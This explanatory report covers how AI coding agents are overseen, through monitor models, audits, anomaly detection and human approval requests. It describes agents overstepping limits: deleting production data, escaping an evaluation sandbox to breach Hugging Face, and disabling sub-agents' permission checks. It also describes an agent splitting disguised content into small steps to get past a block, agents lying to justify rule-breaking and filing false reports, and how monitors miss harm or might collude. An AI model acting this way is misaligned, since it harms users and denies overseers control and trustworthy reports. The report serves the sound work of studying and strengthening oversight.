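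A monitor as strong as the agent could deliberately cover for it or make the same mistake. Anthropic looked for deliberate cover-ups by giving its models chances to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of themselves, and saw nothing worrying. This is weak evidence, since the scenarios were few and probably unrealistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading. Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by searching for particular words. They found few important cases that the monitors had missed.

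An AI monitor may catch an agent's honest mistakes even if both are the same model. In Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5, separate copies of the model usually recognised signs that a system was real, which the model had explained away or ignored during its own run. A model with no task to finish can apparently notice things that it overlooks while working, which is a reason to give the monitor a fresh copy of the evidence.

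### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time, was monitoring 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the system read the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of a session ending. It categorized each suspicious case, rated its severity, and alerted staff so they could investigate.

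In one case, an agent tried several ways around an "Access is denied" error. It disguised suspicious content and built what it needed in small pieces, so that no single step looked obviously wrong, before settling on a permitted method. OpenAI's instructions had encouraged this behavior, and rewriting them made such cases less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

Over five months, OpenAI's monitoring system scanned tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming.

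That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, whereas Transluce's judge found severe misbehaviour in roughly 1% of the sessions it checked. OpenAI's figure could be lower because the definitions differ, because its agents behaved better, or because its monitor missed most misbehaviour. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many animals a survey missed. If a second search finds only animals that the first found, the first probably found most of them. But the method works only if the two searches are independent, and employees and monitors are both likely to notice conspicuous misbehaviour and miss subtle misbehaviour.

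Random audits could also leave many bad trajectories undetected. If there were 20 million trajectories and a random sample of 3,000 contained no bad ones, the full set could still contain nearly 20,000, about twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

Critics objected that OpenAI was using its newest model to monitor itself, and that a scheming model could fail to report its own copies. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that OpenAI needed to look for collusion, but still thought the most powerful models were the best choice for now. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from models being obsessed with completing the task, or appearing to. Several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory.

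This reply is fairly convincing for overeager agents, which have no obvious reason to protect each other. It is weaker for agents with goals of their own, because the evidence that such agents are rare comes partly from these same monitors.

Using several monitors helps only if they miss different harmful calls. Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of harmful calls. If their misses are independent, 2.9% of harmful calls get past both, and the company with 10 harmful calls a day catches 1.4 more per day than it would with one monitor. If they miss the same calls, the second monitor catches nothing extra and may add false alarms. The overseer should therefore measure how often the monitors miss the same calls, as well as how often each one misses.

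A monitor also has to receive the traffic. METR estimated in October that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for OpenAI's monitoring, compared with only about 75% to 94% of other internal agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*).

### Why METR doubted Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. Misalignment here means a model acting against what its developer or user intends. The report rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low".

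Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

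The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but didn't, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review.

METR's doubt matters because a lack of alarms is reassuring only if the monitor would probably have raised one had the agent done serious harm. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent sometimes does such harm. A period without alarms lowers that estimate to about 1% if the monitor had a 90% chance of detecting the harm, but only to about 7% if it had a 30% chance.

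Some of the gaps are public. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's blog post about the report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the main monitor reads:

| Internal traffic | Share sampled |
|---|---|
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic through the API that shows signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02% |

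Sampling 25% of calls covers more than a quarter of the agent's work, because each call to the model includes the earlier part of the session. If a harmful action is followed by five more calls, it has an 82% chance of reaching the monitor (1 − 0.75⁶), assuming the samples are independent. An action in the last call has only a 25% chance. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the monitor would read nothing from 82% of sessions with 100 calls.

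The blog post also describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging the AI use of the employee involved, and old instructions had caused the main agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. Staff discovered the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

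A monitor can also read a harmful action and miss it among harmless ones. On a small set of hard test cases, Anthropic's monitor caught 87%. It caught 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, and 32% when Anthropic added another 200,000 tokens after it. Anthropic says the last test is less like its real system, which checks a long session many times. An overseer of long sessions should probably also check them repeatedly instead of reading everything at the end.

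Later filters can discard cases that the monitor flags. Anthropic added five transcripts of staged misbehaviour to a day's real traffic, and its second stage passed on four of them. With only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The first stage also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many cluster jobs, but neither reached a researcher through the system. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

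Even so, monitoring found things that other checks missed, including several cases of dishonesty. Anthropic had also trained a model to put flaws into code only after it used the same memory file in several sessions. The company's pre-release audit missed this model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

### What each method needs and misses

| | Random audits | Anomaly detection | Monitor model |
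|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer needs beforehand | A complete list of actions or sessions | Many examples of normal work | A description of harmful behaviour and the limits of the task |
| What it catches | Common problems, even if nobody expected them | Activity unlike past work | Harm that a reader can recognise from the transcript |
| What it misses | Most rare harm | Harm that looks ordinary | Harm that it doesn't understand or mistakes for permitted work |
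| Delay | Usually hours or days | Often under a second | Seconds if it checks before the action, longer if it reads finished sessions |
| Main cost | People's time | False alarms whenever the work changes | Computing, plus people's time for false alarms |

Random audits require the least knowledge of what might go wrong. Anomaly detection requires knowledge of what normal work looks like, but not of what harm looks like. However, distance-based detectors tend to flag work in a new programming language as readily as an attack. A monitor model can evaluate what an action means, so it can allow the new language and still flag a polite request to send a customer list to a stranger.

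### Forty-eight reviews a day

The company's agent makes 10,000 calls a day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose a reviewer has 24 minutes a day and spends 30 seconds on each call, which is enough time for 48 calls. Anthropic's two-stage classifier, with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, would flag about that many, 40 of them harmless and 8 harmful. A random sample of 48 calls would include a harmful one about one day in twenty.

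In MAADBench, the best anomaly detector trained only on normal steps had a ranking score of 0.70, which allows a rough estimate. If the scores of harmful and harmless calls follow two bell curves of equal width, the 48 most unusual calls each day would include about 0.3 harmful ones, or one every three days.

| How the company chooses the 48 calls | Harmful calls found per day | Reading time needed to find 8 |
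|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.05 | 67 hours |
| Most unusual first | 0.3 | 45 hours |
| Flags from the classifier | 8 | 24 minutes |

These figures are only illustrative, because the error rates come from different test sets. The false alarm rate comes from real calls at Anthropic, the miss rate from 52 overeager actions, and the ranking score from agents solving escape-room puzzles. The figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful call. The reading times leave out the cost of running the classifier, but random reading would be a cheaper way to find the same harm only if the classifier cost more per day than about 66 hours of a reviewer's time.

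About 83% of the classifier's flags in this example are false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports a smaller share, with 39.4% to 57.9% of monitor alarms raised on safe trajectories, but harm may be much more common in its test sets than one call in 1,000.

The classifier's advantage also depends on the kind of harm. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested, Claude Code's classifier blocked unauthorised actions slightly less often than authorised ones. A call flagged by such a classifier would be slightly less likely to be harmful than a call chosen at random, so the reviewer would do just as well ignoring the flags. Random audits are inefficient, but they are just as likely to include a harmful call when the harm is well disguised.

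### Using the methods together

Overseers can use the less resource-intensive methods first to reduce how much the others must review. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a simple search for signs of internet access discarded 98% of the transcripts before Claude read the remaining 9.2 million. A person reading those at one a minute would have needed more than 150,000 hours.

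The drawback is that anything one stage discards never reaches the next. If the first stage catches 87% of harmful sessions and the second passes on 80% of those, human reviewers see only about 70% of the harmful sessions. Reviewers can also discard real problems. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

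Anomaly detection is more useful if its alarms go to a monitor model first. The model can read 500 unusual calls and clear the harmless ones before a person has to look. It can also compare sessions. *Hacking or Just Failing?* reports that comparison raised the best model's result from 45% to 63% on TRACE, a test of how well models detect cheating in code. An overseer could give the monitor several sessions on the same task, so an agent that finished suspiciously fast would stand out.

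Random audits can then check whether the other methods are working. A reviewer who read only 10 of the company's unflagged calls a day would find a harmful one about once every 500 days. Planting examples of harmful behaviour measures the miss rate much faster, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

A small random audit is much better at finding gaps in the monitor's coverage than at finding harm, because gaps can be common even when harm is rare. The overseer can pick sessions at random from network records and check whether the monitor read each one, without judging what the agent did.

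## What goes wrong with too many requests, and with too few?

The comparison of 48 reviews a day assumed that the reviewer recognises every harmful call, but people whom Anthropic tested on approval requests caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused an agent's commands as it went along. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers knew the study was an evaluation but not what it measured. The researchers also gave the same commands to Claude Code's classifier. The figures in Anthropic's account allow a full comparison:

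| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

People added very little to the classifier. A tester who saw only the commands it had allowed would have caught 6 of the 116 that should have been stopped, raising the overall share of such commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

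The testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Testers missed 83% of dangerous commands before they had much time to tire, so fatigue can't be the main problem. Most of them apparently weren't reading the requests closely from the start, and reducing the number of requests wouldn't fix that by itself.

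Under the cost rule, a flag is worth showing to a fresh reviewer, who catches 17%, if it has more than a 1.2% chance of being right. For a tired reviewer, who catches 5%, the chance must be more than 4%. The detector whose flags were right 1.8% of the time would be worth using only with a fresh reviewer.

The catch rate in real work could be well above or below the study's 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could delete a week of their work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a subtler command would have been harder to spot.

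### Approvals in ordinary use

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests is, by itself, weak evidence of inattention. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful call and no others would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic, so they evidently do push back when the question is about the direction of the work. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another design, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

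Anthropic also looked for actual harm. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was, from 0 (an overwritten scratch file) to 10 (leaking a company's entire source code), and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least 7, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

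These sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have had more chances to damage a production database. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and flagging may have worked differently in the two modes. The result is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show how much harm switching modes would prevent.

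### Lost work and abandoned checks

Requests also delay the agent's work. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more sets of code changes. Keen or productive teams may have adopted it first, so some of that difference may be unrelated to the requests.

Users who find the requests tiresome can also switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules to let some shell commands through. Many of those rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

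An overseer who counts only the requests people answer will overestimate the protection. If a quarter of sessions have no checks and reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the others, they catch about 10% overall. The company may also lose protection where it matters most, because a user who turns off the checks to avoid questions about routine commands also turns them off for dangerous ones.

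### How asking more can let more through

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulated a reviewer who tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews is

*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *s* × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

Here *C* is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring, *s* is the loss of reliability with each further review, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest reliability the reviewer can reach. Turan set *s* to 0.02 and *r*ₘᵢₙ to 0.2. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews, and it stays there.

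An AI model scored the 125 actions in Turan's collection for risk, and the simulation sent the reviewer every action that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions, but also more of the harmless ones, which use up the reviewer's attention.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
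| 25 | 64% (the best share) | 42% |
| 25 | 100% | 57% |

Turan labelled 83 actions as needing approval or a block. About 35 of them get through at the best threshold, and 47 get through when the reviewer sees every action.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the simulation shows only what would happen if reviewers tired this way. The curve starts at 100% and never drops below 20%, but the testers in Anthropic's study started at 17%. The formula also doesn't include breaks, so the simulated reviewer never recovers.

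The order of the requests also matters. On the same assumptions, a reviewer who could start with the riskiest actions would lose nothing by reviewing the others afterward. Overseers can do this with finished sessions, but usually not with a working agent, because it proposes its actions one at a time.

The testers' catch rates suggest the effect could occur in practice. If the company asked people about all 10,000 calls, nearly every request would come after a reviewer's fiftieth, and at a 5% catch rate the reviewers would stop 0.5 harmful calls a day. If it asked only about the 48 calls that the two-stage classifier flags, 8 of them harmful, a reviewer with a 17% catch rate would stop about 1.4. If it simply blocked all 48, it would stop all 8 harmful calls but also block 40 by mistake, which the agent can usually work around safely.

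### What hospitals have learned about alarms

Hospitals have dealt with false alarms for much longer. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all the monitor data for 461 adults in intensive care, which included 2,558,760 alarms, about 5,500 per patient. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false, according to *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* (Kaski, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2015).

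For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They measured how long a nurse outside a patient's room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm, and counted how many of that patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
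|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and the sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. Some of the delay may have been sensible. Only 1% of the ward's alarms about patients' conditions needed any action, and a nurse who has just seen a child set off the monitor thirty times by wriggling has good reason to think the next alarm has the same cause. But the same reasoning will delay the response to a real emergency.

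In a later video study by Bonafide's group, however, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. People can apparently keep responding quickly to a rare and distinctive alarm even when they respond slowly to the rest. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would triple them over eight hours.

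Fatigue also seems to depend on what people are asked, not only on how long they have worked. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received 1.27 million computer reminders for things like vaccines and screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months.

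If the same is true of agents' overseers, ten requests about one task may do more harm than ten spread over a day, and repeating a question may be especially harmful. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the pattern. Ignoring a vaccine reminder is also much less serious than approving a deletion.

The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. In some cases, hospital staff had deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them.

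### When nobody asks

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database. The founder had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of an agent that ignored limits set before it started. A freeze that exists only as an instruction works only if the agent obeys it. Requiring approval before any command that could delete production data would have interrupted the founder once.

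In another of the paper's cases, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read an alert, understood it and intervened in that time, so only a request before the command ran could have helped. In a third case, an agent began deleting a user's emails in bulk and carried on despite repeated instructions to stop.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 publicly reported incidents, 453 of them in settings where a person was involved in each of the system's contributions. All twelve of their failure types appeared both in those settings and in more autonomous work, so having a person at every step doesn't rule out any of them. The collection can't show how common each type is, because it contains only what people reported. They also note that users often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result.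 In that case, a user who tires of approving every step can only switch to seeing the finished result.

In the most serious known case of missing oversight, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that monitors already covered most of the company's internal coding work and many of its training runs, but not this evaluation.

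OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It had already used the investigation's findings to improve that monitoring, so the monitors it had in July might have done less well, though any monitor would have had a better chance of catching the agents than none. The company learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

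More monitoring would not have been enough by itself, because OpenAI's staff had already received several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a forbidden message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security incident didn't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
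| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and staff opened a security incident | Staff rebuilt the affected service and evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the runs, and traced the breach to the agents the next day |

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between the third and fourth warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. On-call staff may have had good reasons to let the evaluation run, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things. But pausing a test only wastes some computing time and causes a delay, so even a small chance that the agents had escaped would have justified pausing it to check.

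OpenAI describes one agent that did pause, because it reasoned that the task didn't authorise an attack on a real company. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated the message as permission. It should have asked a person instead, because the other agent had no authority to approve the attack. OpenAI now requires agents' reasoning to be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

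### Is human oversight becoming nominal?

Some critics think that adding a person often achieves very little. Passi and Singh call oversight *nominal* when a pause button or an approval request gives the appearance of supervision without the means to supervise. They argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. A user who has to approve a command without knowing what it will delete lacks at least the first two. That user may become a *moral crumple zone*, someone blamed for a failure they were badly placed to prevent.

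Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about the *irony of automation*. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. A developer who no longer writes code may not recognise a bad change to it. Mitchell and her colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

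The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's tester study is strong evidence that people approve requests they haven't properly read, but each person took part in only one session, so it can't show that their skills declined. Much of the evidence for lasting decline comes from other kinds of automation or from uses of AI such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues raise the feedback loop as a possibility but don't test it. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that oversight is nominal partly because people are asked the wrong questions.

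Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Even that would give little protection if both were as inattentive as the testers. If each caught 13.6% of errors and their misses were independent, they would catch about 25% between them.

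These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An agent that tidies a company's code probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

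Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't set a number of approvals. If a company asked a recruiter to confirm each of 500 rejections a day, it would have a record of 500 human decisions, but it would have trouble showing that anyone had effectively overseen the rejections.

### Fewer and larger decisions

An overseer can combine many small requests into one that a person can think about. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. A developer could review forty edits as a set in the twenty minutes it would take to approve them one by one at thirty seconds each, and see how they fit together. The developer can also avoid being asked the same question repeatedly by approving a plan and limits on what the agent may touch before the work starts.

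In a batch of forty edits, the developer can easily miss a bad one, and sees it only after the agent has made it. The overseer should therefore batch only work that the agent can still undo, and ask separately about anything irreversible. Those separate requests should look different from routine ones, since nurses responded much faster to alarms that signalled immediate danger. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital alerts, lists similar remedies, including grading alerts by severity and requiring a written reason for overriding a severe one. These remedies have so far shown promise only in single-site studies.

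### A budget for interruptions

Each request also makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones, and the overseer should count this loss as well as the time the request takes. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 requests, or 0.24 points per request if the decline was steady. Suppose the requests still to come that day include 2 harmful calls, each of which would do 500 units of harm. If the overseer makes one more request now, the reviewer will prevent 2.4 fewer units of harm later (0.0024 × 1,000), which is more than the 1 unit of time the request takes to answer. The total loss is 3.4 units, which raises the threshold for asking a fresh reviewer from 1.2% to 4%.

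Few overseers could calculate this for every request, but a daily limit has much the same effect. If a reviewer can answer 20 requests a day carefully, the overseer can use last week's calls to find a cut-off for expected loss, *p* × *L*, that about 15 calls a day would exceed. This leaves room for five more on busy days.

The overseer must also decide what happens when requests reach the limit. If the agent could then act without approval, it would be unsupervised at busy times. It would be safer to hold irreversible actions until somebody is free and let the agent continue with work it can undo. If requests reach the limit most days, the overseer should narrow the agent's permissions or add reviewers instead of asking the same person more often.

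The right limit depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which the overseer can measure by planting harmless test requests that look dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could prompt a break, a change of task or more training. A single miss would be weak evidence of fatigue in reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. A reviewer who catches 17% of tests would miss ten in a row 16% of the time, compared with 60% for one who catches 5%. One miss would be much better evidence of fatigue in a reviewer who normally catches nine in ten.

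Planted tests take up part of the budget, and they are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A manager who used the results to rank employees would give them a reason to refuse anything that looked like a test. The overseer should use the results to adjust the number of requests, not to review employees' performance.

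## What is the agent's justification worth?

A reviewer who handles only twenty requests a day has time to ask the agent for its reasons. The agent's answer is evidence that an action is safe only if the agent would have been less likely to give that answer for a harmful action.

Bayes' rule shows how much an answer should change the overseer's mind. Let *p* be the overseer's suspicion beforehand, *B* the share of harmful actions for which the agent can give such an answer, and *G* the share of harmless ones. The suspicion afterwards is

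*pB* / [*pB* + (1 − *p*)*G*].

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a flagged action is harmful.

| What the agent provides | Share of harmless actions (*G*) | Share of harmful actions (*B*) | Suspicion if the agent provides it | Suspicion if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible story | 95% | 80% | 4.2% | 17% |
| Evidence that checks out | 95% | 10% | 0.6% | 49% |

With the losses used earlier, 500 units for a harmful action and 20 for blocking a harmless one, the overseer should block an action if suspicion is above 3.8%. A plausible story leaves suspicion at 4.2%, so the overseer should still block. Verified evidence lowers it to 0.6%, so the overseer can let the action run.

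These percentages are invented, but an overseer could estimate real ones by replaying past incidents up to the harmful step, asking the agent for its reasons and counting the convincing answers.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines favourable evidence in the same way. News is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and good if it becomes more likely as the truth gets better. Milgrom proves that one piece of news is better than another for every starting belief only if it becomes more likely relative to the other as the truth gets better. A trusting overseer and a suspicious one should therefore agree on which answers are more reassuring, even if they make different decisions.

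### Cheap talk and verifiable evidence

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows something and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the receiver learns nothing useful from the messages if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

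Suppose an agent's actions carry risks spread evenly from 0 to 100. The overseer wants the level of scrutiny to match the risk, but the agent always prefers 10 points less scrutiny. If the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would understate them. The overseer can believe at most two different messages, "below 70" and "above 70", and responds to each with the average of its range, 35 or 85. At a risk of 70, the agent wants scrutiny of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it gains nothing by lying. If the agent wanted 25 points less scrutiny, the overseer could learn nothing from any message.

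Language models don't calculate equilibria, but training that rewards an agent for getting approval could have a similar effect. A justification is worth more from an agent that has made an honest mistake, because that agent wants what the user wants. Its answer can still be wrong if it doesn't know the relevant fact.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk and models in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the second kind with a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.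 The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

The argument depends on the buyer being able to check the claim easily. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. An agent's "I checked this carefully" has the same problem. "The job scheduler lists this user as the owner of the job" is much more useful because the overseer can look it up.

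Milgrom also warns that if a buyer has time for only a few facts, the seller will present the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst fact presented. An agent with 200 tool results could likewise pick the three that look best, so the overseer should choose some of the evidence.

People may not be suspicious enough of missing information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting about what they weren't told unless they got repeated feedback. An overseer can guard against this by deciding in advance to count missing evidence against an action, though not as proof of harm, since an honest agent may not have the evidence.

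### Why Anthropic hides the agent's prose

Anthropic doesn't show its action classifier what the agent writes about its actions, so that the classifier will judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the decision. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

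Anthropic doesn't report the size of these differences, and the test set was small. The test also can't separate the effect of the prose from that of the tool results, because the company added both at once. The earlier experiment with and without Mythos 5's reasoning is clearer evidence against showing a monitor the agent's own account.

Tool results can be valuable, however. They helped when Yang and colleagues' checkers needed to know who owned a job, because an ownership record is evidence in a way that the agent's statement isn't.

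An agent's claim to have permission is especially misleading when another agent gave the permission. If one agent delegates a task to a second, the instruction appears in the second agent's transcript as a user's message, so everything within the task looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request.

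### False claims before and after an action

An overseer who catches an agent in a false justification has strong evidence that the action breaks the rules. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) analysed 894 changes that agents made in a simulated airline's customer service system. The agents were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For 26% of the 227 changes that broke the airline's rules, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that the booking was less than 24 hours old. It did this for none of the 667 permitted changes.

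Zero cases in 667 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.45%. Even at that rate, a confirmed false claim would raise a 5% suspicion to about 75%. The absence of one would lower it only to 3–4%, because most rule-breaking changes came without a false claim. Some of this contrast is expected, because an agent rarely needs to invent a reason for something the rules allow. The overseer also has to discover that the claim is false, for example by looking up the booking date.

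Fayyazi and colleagues also built pairs of tasks that differed in only one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determined whether the agent was allowed to take a critical action. Four newer open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) took the forbidden action in 2% to 13% of runs after reading that fact. In some of those runs, the agent asked for permission after it had acted. Across 1,081 knowing violations by three of the models, the agent's final report was false in 70% of the cases with such a late request and 8% of the others.

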